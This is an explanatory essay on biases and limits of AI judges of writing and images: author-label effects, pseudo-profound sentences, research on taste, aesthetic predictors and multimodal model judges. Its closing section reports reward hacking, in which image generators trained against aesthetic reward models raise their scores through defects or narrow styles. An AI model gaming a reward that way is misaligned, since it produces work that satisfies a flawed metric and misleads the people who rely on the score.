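The Star gives no scores, so it is hard to say how large the effect was. Preferring the nonsense to the original three sentences would not be very damning, because the original is flat and a reader might reasonably prefer something strange to something dull. The rewriting also added rich vocabulary and removed sense at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the rich vocabulary and compare a version that makes sense with one that doesn't. The small models in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* failed a similar test with scrambled stories.

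Heilig's and Moëll's results are compatible. Moëll removed impressive words from texts that kept their structure and voice, while Heilig added them to a text that had little of either. A model might rely on vocabulary mainly when a text has little else to judge.

After the first experiment, Heilig noticed GPT labelling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model might also have learned about the phrases from his published account, or the label might just be an accurate description of some very odd sentences. In any case, testers can't rely on phrases that are already public, but they can easily make new ones from the same categories. A model that had only learned to spot the old phrases would still fail on the new ones.

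Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that such prose can "short circuit" a model's judgement. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. He was more worried about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use models to review submissions. An author could then gain by writing prose that exploits the model's weakness.

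### Pseudo-profound sentences

Psychologists have studied a similar weakness in people. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate the profundity of sentences that sound deep but mean nothing, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on 30 of these sentences, along with ten mundane and ten motivational statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the nonsense 2.56 on average. The average reported for the models was 3.70, though this seems to come from GPT-4 alone.

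The paper treats 3 as the dividing line and concludes that people, unlike most of the models, recognised the sentences as not profound. The scale's labels don't support such a sharp contrast, because 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound", so the average person found some depth in sentences that had none. People also rated the nonsense above the mundane statements. Shevlin is therefore partly right, because people share the models' weakness, though to a lesser degree. People with higher verbal intelligence or a habit of thinking things over tend to be better at spotting the nonsense.

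GPT-4 overrated the mundane and motivational statements about as much as the nonsense, which suggests that it overrates statements in general rather than nonsense in particular. But most of the smaller models overrated the nonsense more than the other statements.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference, which fits Heilig's experience with later models. Including examples in the prompt lowered its ratings of the nonsense to the human level and hardly changed its ratings of the other statements. GPT-4 could evidently separate the two once it had a standard to follow, although the examples may have taught it only to mark down sentences of that type.

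Training on human preferences may be part of the cause. The version of Llama-2 with this training rated every statement as more profound than the version without it did. However, this compares only one pair of models, and all the models in the study are now obsolete. The ratings also measured profundity, which is not the same as literary quality. Giving Heilig's sentences to both people and current models would be the most direct test of Shevlin's reply.

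### Author labels on the same passages

Changing the named author of a text shouldn't affect a judgement that is only about the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. In the story, a passenger gets on a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets advice about clothes from a friend. They took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They showed the pairs to 556 people and 13 language models in the spring of 2025 and asked them to choose the passage that better matched the intended style.

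One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw reversed labels, with Queneau's name on GPT-4's passage. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | 13 models choosing GPT-4's passage | 14 models choosing any model's passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
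| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Shift from correct to reversed (points) | 13.7 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages and the models had no preference. With labels, both people and models became more likely to choose whichever passage had a human's name on it. All 13 models reacted more strongly to the labels than people did on average. The paper describes the models' bias as 2.5 times as strong, but the shift in the second experiment was about 1.9 times the human one, so the exact ratio means little.

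The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so Queneau's reputation may have affected judgements as well as the difference between human and machine. Anyone who had heard of him had a reason to expect a good passage. The researchers therefore repeated the test on models with the labels "a human" and "an award-winning AI", and then with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The shift was about as large each time. They didn't repeat the test on people, so Queneau's reputation could explain part of the human result.

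A judge that struggles to assess a passage might sensibly use the author's name as a clue and assume that a published writer did better than a chatbot. But some of the choices involved facts that a judge could check. One exercise bans the letter *e*, which Wright's translation never uses and GPT-4's version uses nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels but in 23 of 36 with reversed ones. GPT-4o Mini justified its choice by claiming that the passage avoided the letter. Among people, 12 of 31 chose the rule-breaking version under its true label and 6 of 33 chose it under Queneau's name. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign that a human name made people more forgiving.

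### Praise and blame for the same feature

The models' explanations for their choices also changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, Wright imitated the accent through spelling, while GPT-4 mostly added words such as "bloke" and "geezer". Mistral Medium 3 criticised GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when the labels were correct, but called it "more natural and less forced" when they were reversed. Across all 13 models, the share of runs that favoured GPT-4's version rose from 23% to 90%, while people's choices moved by about 12 percentage points.

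GPT-4o Mini first praised the Martians and invented words in Queneau's science fiction passage as imaginative. When the passage was labelled as AI-written, the model still called it creative and humorous, but rejected it as too absurd for the genre.

To find out how common such reversals were, the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second experiment. In each pair, the same model judged the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with reversed ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. Combined with the overall shift of 25.8 points, this implies that the models followed the human label in about 29% of pairs and the AI label in about 3%. In the remaining two-thirds or so, they chose the same passage regardless of the labels.

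When a model discussed in both explanations whether the passages followed the style's formal rules, it switched which passage it favored on that point 30% of the time. The figure was 13% for originality and 9% for clarity. Models may have switched less often on clarity because some of Queneau's passages are plainly difficult to read.

The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations are not evidence of why they chose as they did, and it is unsurprising that the arguments nearly always changed when the choice did. Language models also did the coding, though at least two of the three had to agree before a reversal counted. The result still matters to anyone who asks a model for feedback on a story, because a model can argue fluently for either verdict.

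Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned the bias from text that criticises AI writing, or from training that rewards deference to people. Their experiments don't test either explanation. Some model judges prefer machine-written prose when they don't know the author. This preference can coexist with the label bias, and hiding the authors' names removes only the label bias.

### Stories rated one at a time

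Asking a model to choose between two labelled passages draws attention to the labels. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) instead had models rate single stories. ChatGPT 4 wrote three stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, including one about a prince whose kingdom bans running. Four models (ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3) read each story labelled as the work of a human, an AI, or both together. They completed 100 questionnaires for each combination of model, story and label, for a total of 3,600.

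The models rated the same stories higher when they were labelled as by a human, or by a human working with an AI, than when they were labelled as by an AI alone. The finding therefore doesn't depend on Queneau or on a forced choice. The 3,600 figure comes from repeated runs of four models on three stories, so the evidence is narrower than it looks.

Some of the questions are also poor tests of bias. One asks whether the story could win a literary prize, and another whether critics would consider it important. A model that gave lower ratings for an AI author might be correctly predicting how prize juries and critics would react. This explanation doesn't apply to questions about whether the story is beautiful or boring.

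Experiments on people give mixed results. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people find creative writing less authentic and enjoyable when they think AI helped write it, even if the text is identical. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) describes a study of 1,682 people by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg at Villanova University. Participants liked AI-written stories more than human ones, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them.

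*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on story ratings. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. The gap between the two named authors is about 0.14 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

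This null result is closer to the 13.7-point shift than it looks. If a label really changed ratings by 0.14 standard deviations, and each reader's ratings of two passages varied independently, reversing both labels would shift side-by-side choices by about 8 points. The effect on people is probably real but small, and probably easier to detect when they compare two passages.

The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write. They typically estimated 148 minutes under the human label and 6 minutes under the Claude label, and those who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more. A reader who values effort may therefore have a reason to care who wrote it. As with supportive replies, whether being influenced by the label counts as bias depends on the question people are asked. It would be a mistake in Haverals and Martin's experiment, which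 asked only about style.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both label studies, so it is unknown whether current models are equally sensitive to labels. In the first of Haverals and Martin's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models tested, reacted most strongly to the labels, and Llama 4 Maverick, then one of the newest, reacted least. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and even Llama 4 Maverick reacted more than people did. Repeating the test on newer models would require fresh passages but no new human ratings. The passages would have to be new because a model trained on accounts of the experiment might recognise Queneau's bus story and ignore the labels for that reason alone.

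## Scoring the beauty of photographs and artworks

People can judge a photograph in seconds, so researchers can collect hundreds of votes on each one, whereas a short story takes several minutes to read and usually gets only a handful of ratings. The votes show how much people disagree about a single work. Researchers have also used them to train programs that score the beauty of images, and developers have used those scores to choose training pictures for image generators.

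### Votes from a photography contest

The standard source of such votes is the AVA dataset (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). It contains about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website whose members enter photos in themed contests and score the entries from 1 to 10. Each photo has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210.

The voters were amateur and professional photographers, so they had the practice Hume wanted in a critic. They were also all members of one English-language website between 2002 and 2012, and its customs may have shaped their votes.

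Contest themes affected the votes. "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among the lowest-scoring themes, averaging about 4.8, compared with about 5.5 for the whole collection. Voters may have disliked looking at unhappy pictures, or despair may be hard to photograph well. The photos and scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so a model trained only on them may learn to rate sad pictures as bad.

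Voters tended to agree more in contests that left the subject open, probably because they didn't have to decide whether an entry fitted a theme. Among photos with similar averages, those that divided voters were more often unconventional. One entry in the "Faceless" contest averaged 5.46, but its votes had a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with a typical value of about 1.4. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

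### Predicting the whole spread of votes

Most early programs trained on AVA predicted a photo's average score, or only whether the average was above 5, so they ignored disagreement among voters. Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, trained a neural network to predict the share of votes at each of the ten scores. They took a network that had learned to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with ten outputs that add up to 1.

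To train it, they needed a measure of how far a predicted spread is from the real one. Suppose that on a three-point scale, photo A gets half its votes at 1 and half at 3, while photo B gets all its votes at 2. Both average 2. NIMA's measure compares cumulative shares, meaning the share of votes at or below each score:

| Score | Photo A, cumulative share | Photo B, cumulative share | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
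| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is the square root of the average squared gap:

√((0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) / 3) = 0.41

A program that predicted only averages would treat these photos as identical. Comparing cumulative shares also takes the order of the scores into account. If everyone gives a photo a 1, a prediction of all 2s is 0.58 away and a prediction of all 3s is 0.82 away. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

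The best version of NIMA correctly sorted 81.5% of test photos into those averaging above and below 5, compared with 66.7% for the method in the original AVA paper. Photos average about 5.5, so a program that called every photo good would be right well over half the time, which makes the 81.5% less impressive. NIMA's predicted averages had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the real ones. Unlike earlier programs, NIMA also predicted how much voters disagreed, but it was much worse at this, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 for the standard deviation of the votes.

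Noise in the votes can't explain much of the shortfall on averages. With 210 votes and a standard deviation of 1.4, a photo's average is accurate to about 0.1 points. Even if the photos' true averages had a standard deviation of only half a point, the human ceiling would be about 0.98. This ceiling applies only to predicting DPChallenge members' average rating, and a single viewer may disagree with that average.

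### Shared and private taste

If Anna gives a painting 6 out of 7 and Ben gives it 2, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have been distracted. Johannes Hönekopp separated these possibilities by having people rate the same images twice. He treated a difference between two people as private taste if it persisted in the second round, and as noise if it disappeared. Images that nearly everyone rates highly, or nearly everyone rates poorly, are evidence of shared taste. Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to ratings of facial attractiveness.

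Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method on abstract art. They had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated the images by their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract artworks |
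| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste for particular images | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Some raters being more generous overall | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Private taste made up 36% of taste in faces and 74% in abstract art, after excluding noise and differences in how generously people rated. The other women rated the images as they thought people in general would. Their private share for abstract art was still 68%, so they didn't agree much about what other people like either.

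*The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, a review by Chamberlain (2022), cites a 2010 study in which agreement between viewers was 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images. A larger study by Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), the pattern was similar when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. Agreement of 8% means that people's tastes in art are nearly unrelated, not opposed, so the same page overstates the result in saying that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

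Vessel and colleagues suggest that tastes converge for faces and landscapes because judging them matters in everyday life, whereas few people have to act on their opinion of a painting. Another explanation is that most viewers find much the same meaning in a picture of a beach but have to supply their own for an abstract painting. People who grow up seeing similar things may come to like those things, so shared taste doesn't have to be inborn. Chamberlain cites a study in which both adults and four-year-olds paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them.

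Training in art doesn't necessarily make people agree about the aesthetic effects of artworks. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, art history students agreed with one another no more than lay people did, though the study couldn't test the difference between the groups for statistical significance.

### The limits of one beauty score

A program that gives each image one score for everybody can predict only shared taste. Shared taste accounts for about 19% of the variation in one person's ratings of abstract art, according to figures from Leder and colleagues. The highest possible correlation between a universal score and that person's ratings is the square root of this share, or 0.43. A predictor that also accounted for the person's private taste could reach 0.86.

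| Highest possible correlation with one person's ratings | Faces | Abstract artworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score for everybody | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| A score for each person | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Tests that compare a program with average ratings don't show how poorly it may predict one person's taste. The women's average ratings of the artworks had a reliability of 0.92, because averaging cancels out individual taste along with noise. A universal score could therefore correlate at 0.96 with the average and still poorly predict what any one of the women liked. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of ordinary photographs. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, average beauty ratings of photos had a reliability of 0.976, but two people's ratings typically correlated at only about 0.40.

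These limits come from a narrow group of raters, and they apply to liking. People might agree more about quality.

Personalised predictors try to learn an individual's own taste. *DesignPref* (2025) notes that automatic judges of screen designs have all aimed to predict averaged preferences, and describes an earlier collection of photo ratings that recorded details about each rater for programs to take into account. Personalised predictors suit a photo app that chooses pictures for its user, who can supply the ratings it learns from. They are less useful for a competition, which has to produce one ranking for everybody.

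### Language models as judges of images

Many language models now accept images as well as text, so researchers have started using them to judge visual work. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models on web pages. Professional designers, usually three per page, had rated 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, layout and typography. The models rated screenshots of the same pages.

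The researchers also made damaged copies of some pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or colours. The models saw the original and the copy side by side and had to say which was damaged, what kind of fault it had, and where the fault was. They then had to repair the damaged copy by editing its code.

| Model | Rank correlation with designers | Identified the damaged page | Diagnosis entirely correct | Repair succeeded |
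| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.54 | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.57 | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% |

The five models have similar scores in the first column. But Qwen3.7-Plus, which tied for the best score there, identified the damaged page at a rate not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement with designers about overall quality is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect what designers see.

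A correlation of 0.57 is probably well below the ceiling set by disagreement among human raters. If any two designers' ratings correlated at 0.3, the ceiling for predicting the average of three designers' ratings would be 0.75. The ceiling would be as low as 0.57 only if two designers' ratings correlated at about 0.14.

The two Qwen models also rated the damaged pages on their own. About 85% of the time, they gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original. The damage affected only a few elements on each page, so designers might not have lowered their scores much either. But Qwen3.8-Max identified the damaged page almost 80% of the time when shown both versions, which suggests that it can detect faults in a comparison that it misses or doesn't penalize when rating a single page.

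Successful repairs are not clear evidence of visual judgement. When the researchers removed the screenshots and left only the code and the model's own diagnosis, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded almost as often (33.2%), but Qwen3.8-Max's success rate fell by more than half.

Newer models don't obviously agree with people much better. In *PixelBench* (2026), ten people ranked 12 attempts at each pixel-art task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored each attempt without seeing the others. Its scores had an average Kendall's tau of 0.53 with the people's combined ranking, or 0.56 when it also saw a reference image for the task. Without ties, a tau of 0.56 would mean it put 78% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the people. Whether that is good depends on how often another person would have agreed with the combined ranking.

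*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had two people rate 150 pairs of photo critiques. They gave the same rating only 31.8% of the time, and their ratings correlated at 0.43, which is a low human baseline to compare models with. Four model judges also chose which of two critiques, one by a person and one by a model, would be more useful to the photographer. Cutting the model's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 made every judge choose them less often, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Shorter critiques may really be less useful, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the judge.

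Models seem to do worst on work that requires specialised knowledge. *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (2026) compared three models with experts on 45 pieces of brush calligraphy. GPT-4o's scores were within 0.9 points of the experts' on average, but no model's overall ranking had a statistically significant correlation with theirs. A judge that gave every piece a middling score could produce both results. The sample could also be too small to detect a weak correlation. The models made their largest errors on the hooked stroke, where a judge has to infer how the brush moved from the finished mark.

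### Predictors that choose training images

Image generators learn from billions of pictures collected from the web, and developers use aesthetic predictors to discard low-scoring pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the best-known predictor, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. LAION is a non-profit that publishes image collections. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures the predictor selected.

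LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor on his own. About 60% of its training images came from AVA. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the rest were pictures of logos rated by 18 volunteers. Pictures in the last two groups typically had only one rating each. Schuhmann trained the predictor on average scores, which discarded AVA's record of how much raters disagreed. He also combined votes from themed photo contests with ratings of how much someone liked a picture, as though they measured the same thing.

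Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. This doesn't prove that the predictor undervalues those cultures' art, because many of the images are photographs of objects, and European sculpture scored badly too.

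A second test, on 81,444 mostly modern and Western artworks, avoids much of this problem:

| Artist or genre | Images scoring at least 6.5 | All images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edouard Cortès (Paris street scenes) | 208 | 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard (Paris street scenes) | 168 | 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 1 | 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 0 | 479 |
| Abstract paintings | 0 | 4,968 |

Here the predictor clearly scores realistic views higher than distorted or abstract ones. A developer who kept only images scoring above 6.5 would keep nearly all of the Cortès images and discard nearly all of the Picasso ones. People also agree least about abstract paintings, so a single score is least informative for the pictures that the filter is most likely to remove.

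The audit measured only what the filter keeps. Measuring how the filter changes a generator's output would require training the same generator on filtered and unfiltered images. It's also unclear how much current generators depend on this predictor, since developers now disclose much less about their training images.

Predictors also transfer poorly to other traditions. *HanMoVLM* (2026) found that standard aesthetic scores didn't match people's rankings of Chinese paintings, and that language models rated the paintings better when they followed an expert's reasoning.

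### Predictors as rewards

A filter only selects from existing pictures, but developers can also use a predictor as a reward, adjusting a generator until its pictures score highly. The generator may then produce pictures that score well for the wrong reasons. The same can happen when a writing model is trained with a flawed judge of text.

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), researchers repeatedly adjusted the random starting point from which an image generator drew pictures of animals, aiming only for a higher aesthetic score. The score kept rising while two other measures of quality, which were not used to guide the adjustments, steadily fell. Those two measures are also programs trained on human preferences, so people might not have seen the same decline, but something other than general quality was clearly raising the score.

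*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that many different reward models give high scores to pictures with visible defects. Combining several of these models helped only partly, as one would expect if they make the same mistakes. Adding a small model trained to penalise such defects worked better.

Even a reward with no such faults can make a generator's pictures too similar. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that training on preference scores produced nearly identical characters seen from nearly identical viewpoints. This happens because, when the reward scores each picture separately, the generator gets the highest average score by always producing the kind that scores best, even if another kind scores almost as well.

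Personal taste matters most in scores for beauty. Suppose an image generator can answer a request in two styles, and viewers score each style from 1 to 3. Half of them give the first style a 3 and half give it a 1, for an average of 2. For the second style, 90% give a 2 and the rest give a 3, for an average of 2.1. A generator trained on averages will use only the second style, although five times as many viewers gave the first a 3. Offering one picture in each style would give at least half of the viewers a picture in a style they scored 3.
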